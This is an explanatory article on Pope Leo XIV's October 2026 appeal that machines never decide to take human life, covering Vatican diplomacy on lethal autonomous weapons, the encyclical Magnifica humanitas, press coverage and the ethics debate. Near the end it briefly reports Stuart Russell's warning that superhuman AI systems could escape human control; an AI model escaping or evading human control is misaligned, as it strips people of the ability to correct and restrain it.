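# Pope Leo XIV's October 2026 demand that AI never decide to take a human life

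## What are autonomous weapons, and how did the Vatican come to oppose them?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomats call these weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, and campaigners call them killer robots. Since 2013, governments have discussed whether to ban or restrict them, mostly at United Nations meetings in Geneva, and the Vatican has taken part from the start. On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV, head of the Catholic Church since May 2025, told AI researchers at the Vatican that people must never delegate certain decisions to machines. He also asked states to take concrete steps toward a ban.

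Vatican diplomats were already making much of this case in 2013, nine years before the release of ChatGPT. The position has since moved from diplomats' speeches into one of the most authoritative kinds of text a pope can issue, and its scope has grown.

### Weapons that pick their own targets

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a person approving that particular strike. For example, a crew might launch a small armed aircraft that circles an area until its sensors detect something that matches a stored description of a target, and then dives on it. The crew chooses the area, the time and the description, but not the specific target. The software can be a modern neural network or a simple rule for matching radar signals.

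A remotely piloted drone may look the same from the ground as an autonomous weapon, but a pilot, perhaps thousands of miles away, watches the video, picks the target and fires. In *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones*, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi (2013) called the two kinds of weapon distinct, though he thought they had much the same humanitarian implications. He also saw how drones could gradually become autonomous. Each step of targeting that engineers automate leaves the pilot with less to decide, and a pilot without proper training or enough time may decide very little.

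A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or suspects while a person formally makes the decision. For example, a program might search surveillance data and give an officer a list of suspected enemy positions, but it does not fire on them. Pope Francis, Leo's predecessor, described a civilian case in a speech published in the Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024). Some judges use programs that predict whether a prisoner will reoffend when they decide on home confinement. The judge still signs the order, but Francis warned that the practice sometimes risks letting the machine make the final decision about a person's future.

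Governments disagree on where autonomy begins. In a survey of national positions up to 2020, the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch recorded Norway's description of weapons that search for, identify and attack targets without an operator intervening. The Netherlands reserved the term "fully autonomous" for systems that can change their own goals or alter the conditions their programmers set, and considered those already illegal. The circling aircraft fits Norway's description but probably not the Dutch one, because it never rewrites its instructions. With a definition that narrow, a government could in principle endorse a ban on "fully autonomous weapons" without giving up any weapon it owns.

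The same difficulty applies to early assurances that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist. States including the United States, Russia, France and Israel affirmed this at a Geneva meeting in 2016, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016). Yet Human Rights Watch lists Israel as a country that was developing, testing, producing and using weapons with autonomous functions. Both statements can be true if "lethal autonomous weapons" is defined narrowly enough.

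Campaigners use the broad definition. Mary Wareham (2014), in *Statement to the UN General Assembly First Committee*, spoke of weapons that would select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Vatican used similar wording in 2025, describing systems capable of identifying and striking targets "without direct human intervention". The word "direct" leaves some room for argument about how closely a human must be involved in the strike.

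### The law of war and the Geneva talks

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to all weapons, including autonomous ones. Three of its duties come up constantly in this debate. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means and timing that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be wrong.

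An ammunition truck parked beside a clinic is a lawful target, but the clinic is not. Whether a commander may hit the truck depends on how many patients the blast would probably hurt and how much the ammunition matters to the battle, and there is no common unit for comparing the two. If the truck is likely to leave within the hour, the commander may have to wait. Much of the debate over autonomous weapons is about whether software could make such judgments, and whether letting it do so would be acceptable even if it could.

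The main forum for that dispute is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. It has 128 parties, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The treaty's great advantage is that the major military powers take part, but the parties decide by consensus, so one government can hold up the rest. A Group of Governmental Experts, made up of state delegates, replaced informal expert meetings after 2016 and drafts text on autonomous weapons for the parties to consider.

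Supporters of a ban often cite the CCW's fourth protocol. As the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) and several governments have pointed out, it outlawed blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies widely used them. The precedent shows that states can act early, but it is weaker evidence that they will do so for autonomous weapons. Blinding lasers are one type of weapon, whereas engineers can add autonomy to many existing weapons.

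### Why the Pope has a seat, and how much his words weigh

The Holy See is the Pope's government. It is distinct from Vatican City, the small territory where it sits, and has its own legal personality in international law, so it can sign treaties and exchange ambassadors. It is an observer at the UN, without a vote in the General Assembly, but it is a full party to the CCW. Its delegate speaks there as any other party's does, and the consensus rule applies to the Holy See as much as to the United States.

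The Holy See has no arms industry to protect and no war to plan for, so it can ask for more than most governments would dare. But the Pope is also asking others to accept a military disadvantage that he will never face himself. Any influence he has here comes from persuading people, starting with the world's 1.4 billion Catholics.

Catholics do not owe the same assent to everything a pope says. In *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, Maryann Cusimano Love (2026) ranks apostolic constitutions highest, encyclicals just below them, and mere remarks, which Catholics need not follow, at the bottom. She is a consultant to the Holy See's mission at the UN and sympathetic to its case. An encyclical is a papal letter and is among the most authoritative forms of ordinary Catholic teaching. That does not make it infallible, but Catholics cannot dismiss it as the Pope's private view. A speech to a visiting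 group, such as the one of 30 October, has much less authority on its own, but any teaching it repeats from an encyclical keeps the encyclical's authority.

### The diplomats make the case, 2013 to 2021

The Vatican's concern about autonomous weapons grew out of its concern about drones. In November 2013, the CCW parties were considering whether to open talks on autonomy. Tomasi, then the Holy See's representative in Geneva, supported the proposal but spent most of his speaking time on armed drones. He asked who is responsible for a violation when the pilot is on another continent, and whether war becomes more attractive to a government whose own soldiers face no risk. Both later became standard questions about autonomous weapons. He also said that automated systems rely on their programming and have no innate capacity to tell right from wrong.

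The parties agreed to talk, and the first expert meeting opened in May 2014. This time Tomasi addressed the principle directly. He asked whether machines with excellent programming, able to follow the law of war, could truly replace humans in decisions over life and death, and replied, "The answer is no." Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014) contains the full speech.

Tomasi argued that telling a fighter from a civilian in the heat of battle, or weighing military gain against suffering, was not a technical problem that programmers could solve. Better engineering might one day weaken that argument. But he added that technical compliance with distinction and proportionality would not be enough "even if possible", because no human being would then take a meaningful part in the decision to kill another. Test results can neither support nor refute this second argument, which does not depend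 on the first. The Vatican has relied on both ever since.

His practical worries were that large states would develop the weapons, others would copy them without much difficulty, and nobody would be sufficiently accountable for the violations that followed. Five parties explicitly called for a ban at that meeting: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See. Pakistan had been the first country to do so, a year earlier.

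Tomasi made the demand more exact in April 2015, when he told the next expert meeting that states would be wise to prohibit systems with lethal capacity that escape effective human control (Vatican Radio, 2015). He objected less to autonomy than to the combination of lethal power with a possible loss of control, so his objection does not apply to a mine-clearing robot, however autonomous. His wording left open whether a weapon that picks its own targets can ever count as being under effective control, and a government that believes it can could accept the wording and keep the weapon.

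The Holy See's mission also circulated a longer paper that month, now in a collection of Vatican documents available from Stop Killer Robots (2021). It argues, as later papal texts mostly do not, that a machine might meet the legal tests of distinction and proportionality and still do serious harm, because people live in dread when armed robots may strike them at unexpected moments. The mission compared this dread with the terror that the sirens of German dive bombers spread among civilians in the Second World War. It concluded that humanitarian law is necessary but does not cover everything that is wrong with such weapons.

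The legal scholar Diego Mauri, who examined the Holy See's statements and doctrine, argues that the moral unacceptability of autonomous killing may gain legal standing through the Martens Clause, which has appeared in treaties on the law of war since 1899. Under this clause, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience even when no specific rule covers their case.

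Vatican Radio (2016) reported that by December 2016 the Holy See's delegation had given the CCW parties a position paper and a working paper. Five years later, Lisa Zengarini (2021), in *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*, described the Holy See's disappointment at how little progress the experts had made toward negotiating a binding treaty. The reasons appear in the Human Rights Watch survey. Russia consistently opposed a legally binding instrument, the United States called one premature, and Britain considered existing law sufficient. Israel suggested that autonomous weapons might obey the law of war better than human soldiers do, nearly the opposite of Tomasi's claim about ability.

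### Francis takes it to the G7

The Vatican's opposition was easy to miss outside disarmament circles until 14 June 2024, when Francis spoke about AI to the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, at Borgo Egnazia in southern Italy. He was the first pope to attend a G7 summit, according to ANSA's *Pope says no machine can take human life* (2024). His schedule that day included private meetings with the leaders of the United States, India and Turkey, three countries that Human Rights Watch had listed as investing in weapons with autonomous functions.

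Francis based his argument on a distinction between choosing and deciding. He said a machine can choose one possibility among several, using either fixed criteria or statistical inference. Deciding also requires practical evaluation, the wisdom that Greek philosophers called *phronesis*, which he said only human beings are capable of. He concluded that decisions must always remain with people, even in urgent situations.

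He then asked governments to reconsider the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use", starting with a concrete commitment to greater human control. Newspapers carried his next sentence: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." In Francis's vocabulary, machines can choose, meaning they can make a technical selection, but they cannot make true decisions. He was therefore ruling out even an accurate technical selection when it picks a person to kill.

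The speech gave the Vatican's diplomats a memorable line. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, who now held the Geneva post, opened with it when he addressed the Group of Governmental Experts on 26 August 2024, as CBCEW's *Holy See* (2024) records. He asked for a legally binding instrument and, until states had one, an immediate moratorium on developing or using the weapons, according to Catholic News World's *Vatican's UN Observer, Archbishop Balestrero, Calls for a Ban* (2024). This went further than the G7 text, in which Francis asked states to reconsider developing the weapons but to ban only their use.

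### *Antiqua et nova*

In January 2025, the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education issued *Antiqua et nova* ("old and new"), a long doctrinal note on artificial and human intelligence. Francis approved the text on 14 January and the Vatican released it two weeks later, according to USCCB's *Morality of AI depends on human choices, Vatican says in new document*. The social ethicist Alexander Filipović, in a work with the same title as the note, describes it as a summary of earlier Vatican statements that also offers an overall account.

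In six paragraphs on warfare in the full text (Holy See Press Office, 2025), the two departments defined lethal autonomous weapons, repeated Francis's call to prohibit their use, and explained that the weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgment. They also tied the old worry that such weapons make war easier to the settled Catholic teaching that war may only be a last resort in legitimate self-defence. A weapon that makes war more viable works against that principle even if every strike is lawful.

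The departments were less convincing when they called it "a small step" from machines that kill with precision to machines capable of large-scale destruction, because they did not explain why the step is small. They linked this to some AI researchers' fear that the technology could threaten humanity's survival. In the next paragraph, they wrote that the more immediate concern is people with malicious intentions. That fits better with the rest of the note, where AI is a tool and only persons are morally responsible.

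### Leo XIV

Francis died in April 2025, and the cardinals elected Robert Prevost, an American, who took the name Leo XIV. Within days he connected the name to AI. Leo XIII had answered the first industrial revolution with *Rerum novarum*, his 1891 encyclical on labour, and the new pope said that the Church now faced "another industrial revolution" together with developments in artificial intelligence. The Pillar's *Magnifica humanitas* (2026) quotes the passage, in which Leo spoke of challenges to human dignity, justice and labour but did not mention weapons. These first remarks placed AI among the great social questions on which popes write encyclicals, and commentators began to expect one.

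A year later, on 15 May 2026, Leo signed the encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. The date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*. He presented the encyclical in person ten days later, alongside theologians, cardinals and Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. He told the audience that AI must be "disarmed", a word he said he had chosen deliberately, according to Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*.

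The encyclical gave the requirement of human control over lethal force more authority than any speech or departmental note could. It also broadened the requirement beyond weapons, which Tomasi and Francis had addressed. In a passage quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026), Leo wrote that nobody may delegate the decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes". That wording would seem to cover software that recommends targets for reasons its users cannot follow, even when an officer gives the final order.

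In July 2026 Nobel laureates, AI specialists and former heads of state and government met for two days at Borgo Laudato si', on the papal estate outside Rome. On 16 July, on the city's Capitoline Hill, they signed a declaration that extended the concern to nuclear weapons. According to InfoVaticana's *El Vaticano impulsa una declaración internacional* (2026), the signatories endorsed several proposals from the encyclical and called for negotiations on eliminating nuclear weapons. In the meantime they wanted a treaty against building AI into the command, control and launch of nuclear weapons without effective human supervision, and insisted that no automated system should ever make the final decision to use one.

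The Rome declaration is neither Church teaching nor an agreement between governments, and its signatories have no authority to bind anyone. The treaty it proposes would still allow AI to sift early-warning data or advise a commander under effective supervision, so how much it would restrict again depends on what "effective" means.

On 28 August Leo received members of the International Institute of Administrative Sciences, whose field is public administration. He said one of today's serious problems was that "decisions concerning human life are being entrusted to machines", as quoted in Catholic Culture's *Pope applauds institute’s attention to AI*. He also wondered whether people would be able to control these machines in future, and complained that the technology was in the hands of large companies that the state struggles to regulate.

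Tomasi had spoken in 2014 about a future possibility, while Leo was describing something he believed was already happening. Leo's audience also had no particular connection to armies. "Decisions concerning human life" can mean missile strikes, but it can also mean officials' decisions about who gets a hospital bed, receives benefits or goes to prison.

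## What exactly did Leo XIV say on 30 October 2026?

Leo's address was short, and most of it was not about weapons. He offered a group of scientists and Vatican officials five "considerations" on AI. His appeal for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons took up half a sentence at the end of the third. Many journalists focused their reports on that half sentence, and some wrongly attributed a line from Pope Francis to him.

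### The meeting

Leo spoke on a Friday morning in the Consistory Hall of the Apostolic Palace to people attending a dialogue between the Vatican and scientists on the future of AI. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* reports that the dialogue was organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics think tank, and the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of AI. Participants included the institute's chairman, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark; Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who leads an association for safe and ethical AI; and members of the Vatican's AI commission.

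According to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026), the day gave that commission a chance to engage with experts. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in a blog post, *Report from the Vatican* (2026), that Tegmark, Russell and Valérie Pisano addressed a small private meeting before the group saw the Pope. Tegmark had recommendations for what the commission might put forward, so the scientists were there partly to advise.

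None of the participants named in these accounts came from an army or an arms company. Leo spoke to his audience as people who already agreed with him on much. He told them he thought they shared a certain unease about how AI was developing, and that people could see the right direction but were not doing enough to move in it.

### Five considerations

Before making his own points, Leo recalled Francis's speech to the G7, in which Francis called AI an "exciting and fearsome tool" and insisted that nobody should ever entrust a machine with the choice to take a human life. Leo called those words more timely than ever. He said he had tried to discuss such questions in more depth in *Magnifica humanitas*, which he cited by paragraph number throughout the rest of the address.

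His first consideration was that the future of AI is "not pre-determined". Because people build the technology, he said, they have a responsibility to guide it, change it and, when necessary, reject some of its applications. He warned that those who see AI development only as a race may forget the people left behind. He also said that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. By Marcus's account, Pisano had argued that morning that people were mistaking the present course for an inevitable one. The argument matters for weapons because governments often defend an arms programme by saying that someone will build the weapon anyway. Leo's answer is that building it is still a choice, though he did not explain how one country could safely choose differently while its rivals carried on.

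The second was that "machines are tools, not persons". Leo quoted his encyclical's statement that AI systems do not undergo experiences, have no body and feel neither joy nor pain. He then criticised proposals to give them rights or legal personhood, because this could obscure human responsibility and leave injured people to confront "a faceless entity". For example, if a hospital's software caused a patient's death and the law treated the software as a person, the hospital and the manufacturer might direct the family's claim at the software, which cannot pay, apologise or go to prison.

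The argument about responsibility is the stronger of the two. The law has long treated companies as persons for some purposes, though they have no experiences either, so a lack of feeling does not settle the legal question. The risk that people will use a machine to avoid responsibility does count against legal personhood, whether or not the machine has experiences. Responsibility also matters to the next consideration, because a tool cannot be held responsible for a killing.

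The passage on weapons is in the third consideration, which covers decisions that people must never delegate. In the fourth, Leo said AI must serve the common good rather than the interests of a privileged few, and asked that the benefits of innovation, such as care and knowledge, reach those most in need.

He called the fifth challenge "perhaps the most urgent". He said that people already know many of the right ethical principles but lack the institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for harm. He did not say which institutions he had in mind, or whether governments should create new ones or strengthen those they have.

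### Three statements about life and death

Leo opened the third consideration with the words "certain decisions must never be delegated". He said that officials who put someone on a target list or in a border control database may come to see that person only as a piece of data. He said any decision that affects a person's life or liberty, or that involves force, must be under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". He therefore called for AI to be "disarmed" and encouraged the governments due to meet in Geneva the following month to take "concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons".

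The address therefore contains Francis's sentence about killing, a broader rule of Leo's own, and a request to governments. Much of the coverage treated these as a single demand, although they would require different things.

Francis's sentence covers only the taking of life and has no exceptions. Leo repeated it in indirect speech, with a reference to the G7 address, before his five considerations. He plainly agrees with it. A journalist can fairly report that Leo opposes letting machines choose whom to kill, but should not print the sentence in quotation marks as his.

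Leo's rule reaches much further, because decisions about freedom include arrests, prison sentences and refusals at a border. It is also less absolute, since it requires human oversight of these decisions but does not forbid software from contributing to them. The requirement that decisions be "subject to oversight" is in some tension with the words he used to introduce it, "never delegated". A manager who lets an assistant choose suppliers and reviews the choices every month still oversees the decisions, but has delegated them. Leo presumably meant the stricter version, since he put it first and the encyclical also forbids delegating lethal decisions, but a government that prefers the looser version can quote him too.

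The request to states is the narrowest of the three, and Leo phrased it mildly. He used "must" when stating his rule, but he only "encouraged" governments to take steps toward a ban. A government that agreed to open negotiations could say it had done as he asked. The Holy See's diplomats had gone further in August 2024, under Pope Francis, when they called for a binding treaty and an immediate moratorium.

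If the circling armed aircraft described earlier is searching for a person who matches a stored description, Francis's sentence rules it out. Under Leo's rule, whether it is allowed depends on whether a crew that can call it back has effective oversight of the strike. Leo's request would leave the aircraft in service until governments agreed to prohibit it.

In August, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, had already renewed their call for "specific prohibitions and restrictions" on autonomous weapons. *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reports that they described the CCW's November review conference, to which Leo also appealed, as the clearest path to negotiating a binding instrument. Their wording would allow states to ban some autonomous weapons and only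 regulate others. Leo asked states to move toward banning lethal autonomous weapons as a class, but he did not define the class, so the two appeals may differ less than they seem to.

### "Control" or "oversight"?

The Vatican published the address in English, Italian and Spanish. The Italian version, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), has no note on which language came first, so neither the Italian nor the English is clearly more authoritative. They differ in two places in the third consideration, and one of the differences affects what the rule requires.

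| Passage | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|
| First consideration: consequences nobody can foresee or control | *controllate* | controlled |
| Third: the list that reduces a person to data | *lista di soggetti sospetti* (list of suspects) | target list |
| Third: what decisions on life, freedom and force require | *controllo umano* | human oversight |
| Fifth: what institutions should provide | *supervisione indipendente* | independent oversight |

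Overseeing a process means watching it and being able to step in when it goes wrong, while controlling it means determining what happens. If an officer monitors twenty armed drones on a screen, each picking its own targets, and can press a button to abort, the officer arguably oversees all of them. It is much more doubtful that the officer controls any particular strike. A government that wanted to keep such drones could accept a duty of oversight fairly easily, but would find a duty of control harder to accept.

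The Italian word *controllo* does not settle the matter alone, because it can also mean a simple check. Leo used it that way a sentence earlier, in *controlli di frontiera* (border checks). The fifth consideration is better evidence, because the Italian uses *supervisione* where Leo wanted outside bodies to supervise the development and use of AI. The Italian text therefore has a different word for each task, while the English text uses "oversight" for both.

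The stronger reading also fits the Vatican's record, since Tomasi had already used the word "control" in Geneva in 2015. Leo probably meant that a person must direct the decision, and the English expresses this more loosely. The three adjectives in both languages support this reading, since oversight that cannot change the outcome is hardly effective, and a person who does not know why the software picked a target is hardly informed. Still, delegates who work from the English text will read a weaker word.

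The other difference affects what readers picture more than it affects the rule. The English "target list" suggests an air strike, while the Italian list of suspects suggests a police investigation. Leo's rule covers both force and freedom, so both examples fall under it. But someone who read only the English could think the passage is mainly about war and find the border database out of place, whereas in Italian both examples are about officials keeping records on people.

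### What Leo means by "disarmed"

The published text puts "disarmed" in quotation marks and cites paragraph 110 of *Magnifica humanitas*. There Leo uses the word to mean freeing AI from monopoly and from military, economic and cognitive competition, which is much broader than taking AI out of weapons. He adds that disarming AI does not mean rejecting technology.

Military competition is an arms race, in which each army adopts a system because it fears that its rival will. In economic competition, a company that spends six months on extra safety tests may lose customers to one that does not. Cognitive competition, the least familiar of the three, probably includes rivalry over people's attention and beliefs. Monopoly is a danger even without a race, because a company that had beaten all its competitors would hold a great deal of power over everyone else.

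Under this definition, a country that scrapped all its autonomous weapons would still have "armed" AI if a few firms controlled the technology for their own advantage. A ban on lethal autonomous weapons would therefore be only part of disarmament. Leo took a similarly broad view at UNESCO in Paris in September 2026, when he said that new technologies must serve the human person and not become "yet another instrument of domination and injustice", as Silverman reports.

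In May 2026 he had also compared AI with nuclear energy. The comparison helps explain how someone can want to disarm a technology without abolishing it, since governments have tried to limit nuclear weapons while keeping nuclear power. It is less useful as a guide to enforcement, because inspectors can measure a stock of uranium, but an army can copy targeting software onto another computer in minutes.

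The word "disarmed" is memorable, and Leo has kept to it. The Vatican's Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development used it in the headline of its report on the encyclical's presentation, *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed*. But almost anyone who hears that AI must be "disarmed", between a remark about the use of force and an appeal about weapons, will think of weapons. On 30 October Leo gave his listeners a paragraph number rather than an explanation, so he bears some responsibility for the narrower meaning that most readers took away.

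### How the press reported it

Italian editors liked the word "disarmed". *Papa Leone XIV*, on the technology site Punto Informatico, said in its headline that artificial intelligence "must be disarmed", but left out the inner quotation marks that show Leo was citing a special sense of the word. The Rome pages of *Corriere della Sera* added a reminder that these systems have no *coscienza*, according to the aggregator Zazoom's *Papa Leone* (2026). The Italian word can mean either consciousness or conscience. The closest passage in the five considerations, on machines that do not undergo experiences, is about consciousness, but a reader could easily take the headline as a claim about moral sense.

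A local news site in the Aosta Valley made the clearest mistake. The headline of Valledaostaglocal.it's *Leone XIV* (2026) directly quotes the Pope as saying never to delegate to artificial intelligence the decision to take a human life. The idea is Francis's, but he had spoken of entrusting a machine with a choice, and "delegate" comes from the opening of Leo's third consideration. The headline also replaced "choice" with "decision", which blurred the distinction between the two that Francis's G7 argument was based on. The summary under the headline was more careful, and mentioned effective human control, the weapons ban, shared rules and a fair distribution of benefits.

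The Associated Press began by reporting that the Pope had told the gathering that the "most urgent" challenge was to identify international institutions that could put ethical principles into practice. Leo had said "perhaps the most urgent", so the agency made him sound more certain than he was. It also reported that he opposed delegating life-and-death decisions to machines. It did not mention Geneva, the weapons ban or the word "disarmed", so its readers would not have learned that he had asked governments for anything specific that month.

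Silverman's report for *Newsweek* took nearly the opposite approach, opening with "disarmed" and the Geneva talks. She quoted the rule on human oversight in full and gave the background on the conference that the Associated Press lacked. She credited Francis with his sentence, but only at the end. She did not explain what "disarmed" means in the encyclical or name the organisers of the meeting. She also set the speech beside news that a researcher had resigned from Anthropic and that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman supported slower development. This may have led readers to connect the Pope's appeal with fears of superintelligence, which he did not raise in his five considerations.

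Either emphasis is defensible. Leo himself singled out institutions, but his request about weapons was the only one in the address with a named audience and a date.

Elsewhere, small changes of wording altered what he had asked for. *El papa exhorta a que adopten medidas concretas para prohibir las armas* (2026), from the Spanish news agency EFE, said he exhorted states to adopt concrete measures to prohibit the weapons, which is firmer than encouraging steps toward a ban. *Leo XIV. drängt auf internationale Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz*, from the Austrian Catholic agency Kathpress, applied the call for concrete international steps to regulating AI in general and mentioned the weapons ban further down a list. InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) led with his objection to legal personhood for machines.

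*Pope Leo wants to disarm AI* (Constantin, 2026), published by the technology site The Next Web, is one of the more complete accounts. It covers all five points and names both organisers. But Constantin opens by saying that decisions on life, freedom and force must stay under "human oversight", and leaves out "effective, informed and responsible". Without those words, almost any arrangement that involves a person at some point would meet the requirement.

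### Responses

Marcus gave the warmest response. He reprinted all five considerations in English, wrote that he fully endorsed them, and called Leo "by far the clearest thinker on AI among prominent world leaders". In his remarks that morning, Marcus had agreed with Russell that the industry's current path was untenable, and with Pisano that people still had the power to choose another one.

Tegmark and Russell also made statements, but about the meeting and AI in general rather than the speech. Tegmark said that if the Vatican led firmly on moral questions, it could help to move AI onto "a better pro-human path". Catholic Culture's headline, *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI*, makes it sound as if he was praising something the Vatican had already done. Russell warned that leading developers were trying to build superhuman machines while admitting that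 this could well kill everyone. He wanted them to switch to systems guaranteed to stay under human control.

Russell warns of a different danger from the one in Leo's third consideration. An autonomous weapon can kill people while running quite simple software that does exactly what an army wants. A superhuman system might escape control without ever being used in a weapon. Leo's preference for reliable systems over powerful ones addresses Russell's fear, but his appeal to the states in Geneva does not.

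All three scientists were already worried about AI before the address, so their support is weak evidence that it persuaded anyone. The governments Leo was addressing had more reason to disagree. *Newsweek* emailed the United Nations and the White House the day after the speech, and its report contains no reply from either.

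## Why should a machine never decide to kill?

On 30 October Leo told his listeners which decisions people must never delegate, but he mostly referred them to *Magnifica humanitas* for the reasons. The encyclical deals with AI in war in paragraphs 197 to 200. Its central argument concerns what a moral judgment is and does not depend on how often machines hit the wrong person, so better software would not weaken it. The argument also requires Leo to reject even a machine that would kill fewer innocent people than a soldier would.

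### The argument in the encyclical

In paragraph 197 Leo asks for "the most rigorous ethical constraints" on AI in warfare, and in the next he writes that no algorithm can make war morally acceptable, as Word on Fire's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory* quotes him. The US bishops' conference reproduces his reason for the ban on delegation in USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare*. Set out in steps, with the unstated ones filled in, it runs:

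1. Moral judgment is more than calculation, because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of the other as a person.
2. Artificial systems have no conscience, bear no responsibility and recognise nobody as a person.
3. A decision to kill, or to do something else that nobody can undo, requires moral judgment.
4. Therefore people may not entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems.

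Leo states the first step and the conclusion. He supports the second step elsewhere in the encyclical, in the passage on machines' lack of experience that he quoted on 30 October. Most of the disagreement is about what the third step means, though it looks too obvious to need stating.

The crew of the circling armed aircraft exercises moral judgment when it sets up the attack, so a critic can agree that killing requires a conscience and reply that the crew's was enough. Leo needs the stronger claim that somebody must judge each particular attack. His phrase about recognising the other as a person suggests this claim, since the crew can hardly recognise someone it does not know is there. But the phrase does not settle the matter, because gunners have long fired at people they could not see.

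The word "irreversible" also covers more than Leo could have meant. A car's airbag makes an irreversible decision in a fraction of a second, and occasionally kills someone, yet nobody thinks a driver should have to approve it. The rule makes more sense for decisions directed at a person, such as whom to shoot or whose life support to end.

Leo still wants developers to build good values into AI systems (paragraph 198), even though he says AI should never decide to kill. These positions are compatible because a program that warns an officer about a nearby hospital is better than one that doesn't, even if neither may order the strike. But as developers get better at this, machines will behave more like conscientious people, and it will become harder to say what they lack.

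### The case for machines that kill fewer civilians

Academics have long suggested, as Israel did in Geneva, that autonomous weapons might obey the law of war better than soldiers do. Ronald Arkin, a Georgia Tech roboticist whose research the US Army has partly funded, gave six reasons to expect this in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010).

A robot does not need to protect itself, so when it is unsure about a target it can hold its fire and risk being destroyed. Few people would ask a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier to do the same. Engineers can give a robot sensors that see through walls or in the dark. It feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. It also need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin cites the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in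 1988, apparently partly for this reason. A machine can also combine information from many sources faster than any person, and a robot serving alongside soldiers could record and report any crimes they commit.

His evidence about soldiers is troubling. In a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office, about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating non-combatants by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% of the combined group thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. When asked about a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person, 60% of marines and 45% of soldiers did not agree that they would report him. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants.

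These figures come from one army in one war, and most of the misconduct they record is not killing. They show that the human conscience on which Leo relies is often absent when it is most needed, but not that a machine would do better. Arkin admitted that his own work was very preliminary. In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he described a prototype that his laboratory had tested only in simulation.

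Arkin still argued in that essay that if robots can eventually outperform soldiers in obeying the law of war, using them saves innocent lives and may even be a moral imperative. He compared this with Human Rights Watch's view that armies fighting in cities have a duty to use precision-guided bombs. But he supported a moratorium until the weapons met international standards, wanted them only for narrow military situations alongside soldiers, and said a human must always bear responsibility. Other philosophers have since defended developing such weapons on moral grounds, as in the Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022).

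In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) thought Arkin badly underestimated how hard it is to identify lawful targets. A weapon hunting armed men must tell a rifle from a folded umbrella, then work out whether the man with the rifle is a fighter, since in some countries civilians carry guns as a matter of honour. An unconscious soldier who has lost his unit is not a lawful target, but may look just like one lying in ambush. A weapon hunting tanks must recognise that an old tank in a playground is not a target. Sparrow doubted that a computer could make such distinctions without human-level general intelligence.

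That doubt is weaker now because AI has become far better at interpreting both images and context since 2016, and a permanent ban should not depend on AI getting no better. Even in 2016, Sparrow accepted that the claim that machines could never tell military from civilian targets "simply looks false" for some kinds of fighting. Submarine warfare involves few civilians, and combat aircraft do not look much like anything else. A ban that covers those cases too needs a reason other than the risk of error.

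### One set of numbers, several conclusions

John Danaher, a philosopher of law and technology, offers a hypothetical test in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015). A soldier with sound moral judgment is slow and often misreads the scene, and so selects a wrong target 20% of the time. A machine with no moral judgment does so 5% of the time. If each carries out 100 attacks and every wrong target is one civilian, the soldier kills 20 civilians and the machine kills five.

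In Arkin's view, using the machine saves 15 lives, and anyone who insists on sending the soldier must explain to 15 families why the soldier's conscience mattered more than those lives.

Sparrow replies that Arkin has chosen the wrong standard. If a soldier deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters, it is no defence that others typically kill three. The soldier has a duty to each civilian not to kill them wrongly, and he could have met it. A commander who launches a machine knowing that 5% of its attacks will break the rules has planned for those violations. Sparrow argues that only someone who thinks the total number of deaths is all that matters can be content with that.

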